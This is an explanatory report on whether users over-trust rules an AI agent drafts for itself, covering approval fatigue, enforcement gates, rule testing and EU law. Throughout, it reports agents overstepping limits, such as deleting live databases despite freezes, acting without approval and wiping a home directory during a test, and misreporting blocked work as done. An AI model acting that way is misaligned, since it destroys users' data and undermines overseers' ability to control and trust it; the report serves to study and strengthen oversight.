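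### Authorship, position, wording and enforcement

Changing a rule's position or wording has shifted compliance by more than 50 percentage points in some models. In *Unfinished-Bench*, for example, with no persistence prompts, Gemma 4 31B broke 1.5% of rules when users stated them and 66.0% of the same rules when they appeared in documents. There is no comparable figure for the effect of who wrote the rule, because the studies that compare authors also change what the instructions say, and most of them measure task success rather than compliance.

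Enforcement also has a large effect when software can block every forbidden action, but a partial block may work no better than a clear instruction. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), agents under a written constitution committed no violations in 384 runs, while agents under a software guard committed 22. The two groups also received different information about the policy, so the result does not show that prompts are safer than code.

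An agent that drafts a rule often words it better and puts it in a better place, so users who then expect better compliance are probably right. But if they believe the agent complies because it wrote the rule, they could be misled later. For example, they might trust a vague rule the agent wrote in a file it seldom opens over a clear instruction they wrote in the request.

Authorship itself is most likely to matter in the session where the agent wrote the rule, while the text is still in the context and identifiable as the agent's own. Kumaran and colleagues' quiz results make a small benefit plausible in that case. There is no evident reason to expect a benefit in a new session with no record of who wrote the rule.

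## How could misplaced trust weaken oversight that users set up?

Writing a rule probably doesn't make an agent more likely to follow it in a later session, so a user who believes it does may relax other safeguards without good reason. For example, she might ask an email agent to draft a policy for her inbox, and approve the draft because it looks sensible. Since the policy seems to address the risks, she lets the agent send and delete messages as well as read them, and she checks its work less. The agent then breaks the policy, and she finds out two weeks later, when a client asks why she never replied.

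Evidence supports some steps on this path. Researchers have found gaps in rules that language models write, AI companies have published figures showing that users grant broad permissions and approve almost every request, and several studies describe agents that overstep their instructions. But no known study has followed users along the whole path or tested whether they grant more access or check less because an agent wrote the rules. Those two links are inferences, and users could plausibly grant broad access or check little for reasons unrelated to who wrote the rules.

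### Gaps in the draft

An agent can follow every rule in a file and still do something its user wanted to forbid. *PolicyBank* (2026) attributes such mismatches between written and intended policy to ambiguities, unstated assumptions and logical gaps in ordinary language. For example, the rule "Never send confidential information outside the company" leaves open whether a contractor counts as outside and who decides what is confidential.

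*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) measured gaps of this kind in code that a language model produced when translating written policies into Rego, a programming language for access rules. A typical mistake was to turn a policy about "the assigned nurse" into a rule that admitted every nurse. The model left out the required condition in 60% of the policies that based access on ownership and in 44% of those that based it on status. It also mistranslated 62.5% of the policies that should deny an action, for instance by refusing access by default without writing an active rule against that action. A syntax check does not catch these mistakes, because the code is valid.

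These rates come from a single attempt without review, the baseline for a method designed to do better. A user who revises a draft with an agent might end up with fewer gaps. But the rules applied to people such as nurses, so lax rules would not have given the model more freedom. An agent could leave similar gaps in its own rules without trying to loosen them.

Vague requests make the problem worse. *LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which language models wrote permissions for Amazon's cloud services. The permissions tended to be too broad, largely because the prompts were imprecise or incomplete. A request such as "Write yourself some sensible rules for my inbox" has the same flaws.

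An exception in a rule can weaken oversight as much as an omission. The reasonable-sounding rule "Ask before deleting anything except obvious junk" lets the agent decide what is obvious, which may be the judgement the user was worried about. A model that drafts the rules and then works under them might also make the same mistake twice. If it fails to treat forwarding as a way to share information when it writes the policy, it may do the same when it handles email. A user who trusts the agent that wrote the rules may not look for such gaps, though nobody appears to have tested whether knowing who wrote a rule changes how carefully people read it.

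### Approval and access

Users seem to read some of what agents propose. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of its plans, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. A draft policy is more like a plan, since it arrives rarely and the user can ask for changes. This is a reason to doubt that users would approve a policy without checking it. However, a user may reject a plan because she prefers a different approach, not because she has found a fault. In the experiment with simulated errands, most people trusted the flawed plans as well as the correct ones.

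Many users grant a lot of access. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through a general-purpose tool such as Python, but it does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with such rules. The second kind of permission is almost as broad as the first, because a Python program can also delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

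OpenAI has seen similar behaviour with Codex, its coding agent. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" of users in the company's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python". The researchers attribute this to frustration. An agent that stops every few minutes to ask about a routine command can't work in the background, so people approve commands broadly to avoid the interruptions.

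Frustration could explain all of this without any misplaced trust in rules. Neither company compared users whose agents drafted their own rules with users who wrote the rules themselves. The idea that a reassuring policy leads to wider access therefore rests on an analogy with the students who disclosed more sensitive information when they had more control over its publication.

### Why might users check less?

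Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic, which gave the figure as 93% in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Nearly all of these requests may be harmless, so approving them isn't necessarily careless. To find out how people respond to dangerous requests, Anthropic had an outside company run a study with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

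The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace manual approval with an automated check. But the testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The stakes were equally low throughout, so the drop looks like fatigue, although people who click through requests quickly would also have been more likely to reach 50.

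The published description gives no sign that the testers had seen an agent write its own rules, so people can evidently stop checking for other reasons. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. It found that oversight also varied with risk, task importance, trust and time pressure.

Fatigue explains some cases better than others. In Yan's experiment, people who had set rules in advance faced fewer requests than people who decided on every action, yet they approved a larger share of the overreaching ones. Having set the rules may have reassured them. But people strongly opposed to an action could have set it to "never" and would then not have seen a request for it, so those who did see one were probably more willing to approve it. Yan treats this comparison as exploratory.

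A good track record is another reason to check less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

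This looks more like a change in how users oversee the agent than a loss of oversight. A new user who approves each step has little need to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also interprets the data this way. But users can only interrupt a mistake they notice in time, so this approach works better for a slow, visible mistake than for a single command that deletes a folder. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of experience, because people who never came to trust the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

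These figures are already harder to update, because someone who works without permission requests today may not have chosen that setting. In August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic review the default for new sessions on many of its plans, with a second model checking risky actions instead of the user.

Fatigue, experience with the agent and authorship of the policy should affect users' checking in different ways. If fatigue weakens oversight, users should approve requests more readily as they pile up and become more careful after a break. If the agent's good record is the cause, users should check less as uneventful tasks accumulate and more after a visible failure. An authorship effect should appear with the first request, before users are tired or have seen the agent work. Users who believe the agent wrote the policy would then check less closely than users who believe someone else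 wrote the same policy.

Researchers would need to look for these traces in what users do, because asking them may not be enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, found that participants could describe checking less but might not recognise it as it happened. The user with the email agent could sincerely believe she was still supervising it.

### How agents overstep

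Checking agents less is riskier if they often exceed their instructions. Three studies from late 2026 describe how agents do this, but only one gives a rate.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for complaints that an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 6,623 complaints in 4,367 posts. In 498 of the complaints (7.5%), the agent had done work outside the task. In another 276 (4.2%), it had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking first.

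These percentages are shares of complaints, not of agents' actions or tasks. The study didn't count the tasks that went well, so it can't show how often agents overstep. If complaints about slow agents doubled, the 7.5% would fall even if agents overstepped just as often. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which problems they had encountered, the answers were unrelated to how common each complaint was on Reddit.

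Two larger categories more closely resemble breaking written rules. Agents had ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of the complaints and departed from the expected or agreed course in 11.5%. The researchers paraphrased one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They coded 81 as involving "insufficient control", meaning that users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the system. This category includes "unfollowed constraints", where an agent broke rules that people had set before it ran. Their example is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a company's live database in July 2025 despite an explicit freeze on changes and repeated instructions from the user not to change anything.

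The incidents come from press reports and public databases, which favour dramatic cases. About two-thirds involved systems with little autonomy, such as chatbots. The incidents are good evidence that systems sometimes fail to follow constraints and that these failures can be serious, but not of how common the failures are.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into 286 test tasks. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post there. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, attempted every task in several set-ups. The agents exceeded their instructions in 1,315 of 6,864 runs, or 19.2%. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the set-ups, and giving the models more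 time to reason made almost no difference overall.

Zhang and colleagues claim too much about everyday use when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built the tasks from cases where agents had already gone wrong and included pressures that might push an agent to overstep, so agents should overstep less often in ordinary tasks. However, they counted only the oversteps they had listed for each task in advance, so they may have missed others.

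Agents overstepped their authority in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task, almost the same as the overall rate. This is a problem for users who check only the result, because a finished task doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The researchers did not assign which agents would ask, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of task that prompted a question. But in 214 of the 313 runs (68%) where an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it asked its questions only after the first overstep. A user may take such a question as a sign that the agent checks before acting, when it has already done something she would have refused.

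None of the three studies separately examines rules that an agent wrote for itself, so their failure rates may not apply to those rules. They do show the kind of failure that a trusting user might miss.

### What a small failure rate adds up to

Users who slightly overestimate an agent's compliance can badly underestimate the risk over a day's work. Suppose an agent takes 20 risky actions, each of which could break a rule, and has the same chance *C* of complying each time. If the actions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances for the next, then

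P(at least one violation) = 1 − *C*²⁰

If an agent takes 20 actions in a day with 98% compliance, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%. With 90% compliance, it is 1 − 0.90²⁰ ≈ 88%. A user who expects 98% compliance and gets 90% therefore underestimates the chance of a violation that day by about 55 percentage points, even though their estimate for each action is off by only 8.

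If the user's checking stops a share *d* of violations before they take effect, the chance that any one action is an uncaught violation falls to (1 − *C*) × (1 − *d*). The table sets *d* to 13.6%, the share that Anthropic's testers caught, and, for comparison, to a hypothetical 50%.

| Chance of at least one uncaught violation in 20 actions | No checking | User catches 13.6% | User catches half |
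|---|---|---|---|
| 98% compliance | 33% | 29% | 18% |
| 90% compliance | 88% | 84% | 64% |

A user who checks as poorly as the testers did is hardly better off than one who doesn't check at all. But her approval step may still make her feel safer, which would give her another reason to grant the agent access.

Real actions are unlikely to be independent. Zhang and colleagues had agents repeat 30 of their tasks three times in each of 24 set-ups. The agents finished the task without overstepping in 75.7% of runs. If every run had independently had that chance of success, about 43% of the 720 combinations of task and set-up would have succeeded all three times (0.757³ ≈ 0.43), but 63.6% did. Failures were therefore concentrated in particular combinations, perhaps because an agent that misreads a task tends to misread it again.

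Clustered violations pose a different risk from scattered ones, even when average compliance is the same. Imagine an agent that takes 20 actions per session. It follows a rule for 49 sessions, then loses the rule to context compaction at the start of the fiftieth and breaks it on all 20 actions. Its average compliance is still 98%. The chance of a violation in any one session is only 2%, compared with about 33% if violations occurred independently, but the user who gets the bad session has 20 violations to deal with.

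It also makes a good track record less informative. If an agent had a 10% chance of breaking a rule with each action, it would have only a 12% chance of taking 20 clean actions in a row, so a clean record would be a good reason to trust it. But if the agent breaks rules only in certain conditions, a clean record mainly shows that those conditions haven't come up. Summer Yue apparently discovered this when she moved her agent from a small inbox to a large one.

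Agents may also follow rules less often as a session goes on, as happened with the rule about adding comments to code. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in their sessions. If both patterns hold for the same work, an agent is more likely to break a rule late in a session, when its user is also less likely to notice.

### Finding out too late

Some violations leave no time to react. Wang and colleagues identified 60 incidents in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. Of these, 54 involved highly autonomous systems. In one, an agent running in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

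Some failures go unnoticed. The 73 users in Mittal and colleagues' survey read descriptions of failures and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate more serious types of failure as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing, across 23 types). Acting without needed confirmation was among the types they rated both serious and hard to notice. The ratings are opinions about short scenarios and don't measure what people actually missed. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice and less serious than people who could only imagine it did.

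A user may also realize that she wanted to forbid something only after the agent has done it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. In one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. The students rated the result fairly successful, at 3.70 out of 5 on average. But all 20 named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part, and they rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 out of 5 on average.

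Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", in which people accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent acted without their approval. It also appeared in a scheduling task that the students rated as more successful (4.30), where eight of them were surprised that the agent had saved a file. Whether an action was hard to undo and visible to others seems to have mattered more than how much was at stake. When the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit, the students felt much less need for it to ask first (2.40), although the researchers considered this the highest-stakes task.

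The agent may not have exceeded its instructions, because the email task was to draft and send a message. One student admitted telling it to send the email but still thought it should have paused for a review. The students apparently wanted a rule they had not thought to state. A user reading an agent's draft policy could also fail to notice a missing rule, because "show me each email before you send it" may seem unnecessary until an awkward email has gone out.

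The students' wish to be asked also contrasts with the 97% approval rate in Claude Code. A student who has just seen one email go to a professor is in a very different position from a programmer facing the fiftieth request of the day. People may want the final say over an action but still give the request little thought when it arrives, particularly if most earlier requests were trivial.

After a failure, many users try to fix the agent's rules. Changes to the prompt or standing instructions made up 36% of the longer-term fixes that Mittal and colleagues' participants described, more than any other type. Participants were more likely to propose changing permissions when an agent had exceeded its authority. But people who had experienced a failure tended to favour new instructions and more manual checking, while people who had only imagined one tended to favour changing permissions. If the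 user then asks the agent to write the new instruction, she again has a sensible-looking rule to approve.

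## How can users check and enforce rules an AI helped write?

Users have good reasons to let an agent draft its own rules. It can write a dozen in seconds, and it may cover cases the user would have forgotten, such as archiving or forwarding. It can also turn a vague wish like "Be careful with my inbox" into a rule the user can check, like "Before moving any message to the trash, list it and wait for my approval."

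The drafts still need checking. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), language models turned food-safety regulations into Gherkin, a format that describes required behaviour as scenarios for software to test. Ten people assessed the results for qualities such as completeness and time savings. Of their 105 comments, 64 (61%) pointed out a possible problem, and every reviewer made at least three such comments. This suggests that careful readers can find a lot to fix, but 61% is not the share of drafts with faults, since some drafts drew several comments and others none.

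Users can benefit from a rule that an agent drafted well without relying on the agent's supposed commitment to it. The measures for checking and enforcing a rule work the same way no matter who wrote it.

### Moving the rule into software

The most reliable way to enforce a rule is to turn it into an enforced permission, which holds whatever the model decides. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested how much difference this makes. Their agents managed a simulated purchasing project with steps such as choosing a vendor. Over 44 turns, the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and brought up finished steps again. The agent had to complete the steps that each step depended on before doing it, and could repeat a step only if the user clearly ordered it. A run counted as a success only if the agent made no mistakes.

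The researchers kept the rules the same and varied how the agent learned the state of the project. Some agents had only the conversation, and others also received an accurate checklist every turn. A "directive gate" used software to work out what the rules implied for the current request and gave the agent the result, for example that a step was already done. An "enforcement gate" gave the same directive and also blocked any action that broke the rules. The table shows the results for ten-step projects, with each figure based on 128 runs.

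| Runs without a mistake | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Directive gate | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Enforcement gate | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Enforcement helped the weaker agents most. When the larger model reasoned before each reply, the two gates no longer differed reliably. Even without reasoning, the benefit of enforcement for that model depended partly on the scoring, which counted some replies as violations when the agent cited a step's code while declining to do the step. The strongest models of late 2026 might need enforcement less often, but a user can't easily tell in advance when they will need it.

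An AI had also written the rules that the gate enforced. The model acting as the agent extracted the steps and their order from the user's brief. It was nearly always right about the original plan but less accurate when the user changed the plan halfway through. Across ten set-ups, the larger model behind the gate missed 68 steps it should have done, and the gate had wrongly marked 35 of them as blocked. When the researchers deliberately added about two errors per run to the gate's records, the success rate fell from 98% to 41%.

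Enforcement therefore suits rules that depend on facts software can check, such as whether the user has approved a deletion, rather than rules that require judgement, such as whether an email is important. In a test of airline customer service, a gate based on the airline's policy raised the larger model's success rate from 39% to 54%. The gate made no difference to the smaller model, which rarely broke the policy. In another test, agents had to recognise from ordinary text when a task was due. Enforcing the software's judgement cut the smaller model's score from 63% to 55%, because the gate often refused tasks that were due.

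The experiment also weakly suggests that writing something down affects an agent more than reading it. Agents that kept their own unverified list of finished steps succeeded in 70% of ten-step runs, compared with 55% for agents that saw the accurate checklist. But the result reversed on the test of recognising when a task was due. The list recorded progress instead of setting rules, and the agents updated it throughout the same conversation, so the experiment provides little evidence about a rule that an agent wrote a week earlier. The directive gate also did better than the self-written list.

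Users can describe permissions in plain language instead of writing them formally. In *AC4A* (2026), a user can type a request such as "grant access to calendar for July", and a model converts it into a formal permission for the user to review. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people set limits in plain language, such as never sending a tax file to others, and software enforced them while a real agent worked. Some limits banned something, and others allowed only one thing, such as emailing addresses at a particular company. The second kind also blocks dangers the user never thought of, but it will block more useful work too.

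The conversion can go wrong. Yan built software that used a model to sort an agent's tools into categories such as deleting and spending. In a simulation, a ban on a category missed 14% of the tools that belonged in it and blocked 4% of those that didn't. A user who turns on "never delete" should therefore check which tools the setting covers.

### Approving what cannot be undone

Some actions are useful but hard to reverse, so the user may want to decide on each one. Reviewing requests takes attention, and people often approve them without much thought. What a request shows can also affect their decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and linked 31 of them to prompts that showed a command without explaining its effect. "Run python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

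Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested better prompts on 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

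Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also showed the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. It fell to 24.2% when the prompt linked those steps to the action and stated the combined effect. This last prompt contained the same facts as the one with the log, and the difference between their rates could be due to chance. Volunteers who saw it also took longer to decide, a median of 33 seconds compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

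Users may approve an agent's request too easily, even when the request is clear. In Yan's experiment, 29 of 35 people chose "ask" as their rule for deletion. When the assistant then asked to permanently delete an old work timesheet, which was not part of its task, 17 of the 29 agreed. A user who rarely needs an agent to delete anything permanently would be safer choosing "never" for permanent deletion, and could still let the agent move messages to the trash if the user approves.

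### Testing the draft and getting a second opinion

Trying a rule on made-up cases can expose mistakes that are hard to see in the text. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* compared two ways of having a model turn 372 written policies into code. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the results were correct, meaning the code ran, met style checks, and allowed and refused what it should. When the software broke each policy into parts, checked them and repaired the code after failed tests, 50.3% were correct. Even code that passed might not capture everything the policy's author meant.

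Checks on form alone are much weaker. According to *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), developers of an earlier system planted errors in correct policies, and five checks on how the policies were built caught only 9.2% of the errors. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives an example of the kind of error that gets through. A model asked to let developers read files in "project-data" might grant access to everything whose name begins with "project-". A test that opens a permitted file would pass, so the user would notice the mistake only by also trying a file that the rule should protect, such as "project-salaries".

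The number of tests needed depends on what enforces the rule. Software that blocks a tool should block it every time, so a few tests of each kind of action will reveal most set-up errors. A rule that exists only as text needs many more tests, because the model might follow it in one run and break it in the next. After 20 independent tests without a failure, a failure rate of up to about 14% is still plausible at 95% confidence, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% at the same confidence would take 299 tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the agent's real work.

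A reviewer other than the drafter can help by explaining what the rule permits before being told what it was supposed to mean. If the explanation surprises the user, the wording needs work. The reviewer could be a colleague or a different model, though another copy of the drafting model may well miss the same problems. This is a sensible precaution, but none of these studies compared independent reviewers with the original drafter on an agent's rule file. A developer also learned in August 2026 that a model acting as reviewer shouldn't have the power to delete anything.

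### A home directory lost to a safety test

The developer Sebastien Guillemot was tired of AI agents filling his disk with temporary files. In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) says he asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to build a system that would give each agent its own temporary folder and clear it afterwards. Fable wrote a script to detect which agents were still running. When he said it seemed over-complicated, Fable started an unrequested critical review of the design. Anthropic's safety system then switched the work to Claude Opus 5, and later to the older Opus 4.8.

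Opus 4.8 noticed that a link inside the temporary folder could point to files elsewhere, so clearing the folder might delete those files too. It wrote a delete script that was supposed to work only inside the temporary folder. To check that the script would refuse other targets, Opus 4.8 ran it on Guillemot's home directory, and the directory's contents were lost.

Accounts differ on what failed. Guillemot says the safeguard did not work. *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, says that the safeguard correctly identified the home directory as off limits, but that the clean-up after the test reused a variable that still held the directory's location. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* also attributes the deletion to a "variable collision". The loss came to about 700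 gigabytes and a week's work, although Guillemot had copies of many files online and recovered others from fragments on the disk.

Opus 4.8 wrote both the safeguard and the test, and it ran the test where a mistake could destroy real files. Running it on worthless files on a separate machine or account would have exposed the same bug harmlessly. The switch to an older model may have contributed, but nobody has shown that Fable would have avoided the mistake. Users should treat safety code that an AI wrote as untested, especially when the same AI reports that it works.

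### Checking records instead of asking

An agent's account of its own work can be wrong even when a safeguard works. In the purchasing experiment, the enforcement gate blocked 86 actions by the smaller Qwen model, and in 70 of these cases the agent's reply still read as if it had done the work. When the software immediately notified the agent of each blocked action, none of 89 cases had such a misleading reply.

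Records can also show that a setting doesn't do what its name suggests. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude sometimes acted without asking, and once created an email draft this way. A technical log in the browser showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. When they asked Claude why, it said that it had inferred permission from their request. That explanation may be accurate, but they needed the log to confirm what had happened.

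A useful log records what the tools did rather than the model's account of it. *Janus* (2026) describes software that makes a signed record before an action takes effect, so that an auditor can later check that nobody has altered it. The signature doesn't show that the record was accurate to begin with. In a test with loan applications, the software refused every loan that the model declared to be over the limit. But it paid out four loans in one version of the test and three in another because the model had declared a smaller amount than the application requested.

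Few people will read a complete log every day. The owner of an email agent could instead compare the number of messages in the trash with the number she approved for deletion, and look at the details only if the two numbers differ. This finds violations after the fact, so it is most useful when the messages can still be recovered.

### From "never delete" to a working limit

Suppose an agent drafts the rule "Never delete an email without approval." The user still has to decide what counts as deleting. Archiving hides a message, moving it to the trash usually leaves some time to recover it, and emptying the trash removes it for good. The user also has to decide what counts as approval. If she tells the agent to "clean up my newsletters," she could be approving every deletion in advance or only asking for suggestions.

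She settles on a more exact rule: "Before archiving messages or moving them to the trash, show me a list and wait for me to approve it. Never delete permanently." She then sets matching permissions in software that can control each action separately.

| Action | Setting |
|---|---|
| Read, search and label messages | Allow |
| Archive messages or move them to the trash | Ask each time, with a list of the messages |
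| Permanently delete messages or empty the trash | Never |
| Create or change automatic filters | Ask each time |

Her approval should cover only the messages on the list, so the software should ask again if the list changes after she has seen it. Hossain and colleagues' design similarly checks again if an action's details change after the review.

Before connecting her real inbox, she tries three requests on a test account with 500 unimportant messages.

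| Test | What should happen |
|---|---|
| She asks the agent to delete one newsletter, then refuses the approval request | The newsletter stays in the inbox |
| She writes "I need this inbox empty by noon" and approves nothing | All 500 messages stay where they are |
| She approves a list of 12 messages, and a new one arrives before the agent acts | Exactly 12 messages go to the trash, and the new one stays |

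The second test imitates the pressure that can lead an agent to make an exception. The third checks that the limit still allows useful work. After each test, she checks the account itself instead of relying on the agent's report.

The model still decides which messages to suggest, and it could describe a tax receipt as an old newsletter. The software can reduce this risk by taking the senders and subject lines directly from the mail server, but it can't decide whether she needs the receipt or make her read a list of 300 messages. The written rule is still useful because it tells the agent to prepare one list instead of triggering hundreds of separate requests.

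### Labels, promises and predictions

Interfaces could label rules that the agent only reads as "requested" and rules that software applies as "enforced". The "enforced" label would have to be accurate, and the "Needs approval" setting shows that this isn't guaranteed. No known experiment has tested whether these labels change how much users trust a rule or how much access they grant.

Agents could also avoid making promises, which they sometimes have no means of keeping. After a mistake, an agent could replace "It won't happen again" with "I saved this rule to my memory file. Nothing prevents me from deleting emails if I fail to follow it." This wording might lower users' expectations to a more realistic level, but it could also make the agent seem unusually honest and so increase their trust. Only a test could show which effect is stronger.

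Another option is to have users predict what an agent will do before they approve its rules. The interface could describe a case, such as 40 duplicate receipts in a cluttered inbox, ask whether the agent would delete them without permission, and then show what it did in repeated trials. Users could then compare the compliance they expected with what they observed, which might reveal rules they had wrongly assumed were in the file. This would take time, and a few easy cases could leave users overconfident. It is also untested for rules an agent helped write.

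Researchers have suggested less demanding changes. Yan proposes showing people examples of the requests they will receive if they choose "ask", and giving them a short countdown to cancel a reversible action. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing users which actions they can reverse, and letting them reject one action without rejecting the agent's whole approach. The recommendations draw on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, but neither study tested whether such changes improve people's decisions.

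### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, a tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

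This duty covers only high-risk systems. They include AI for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that amendments delaying them are now in force. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

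An agent that tidies someone's personal inbox would not normally be high-risk, but one that an employer uses to filter job applications probably would be. Article 14 does not mention who wrote a system's rules. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but meeting that requirement does not show that they check more carefully.
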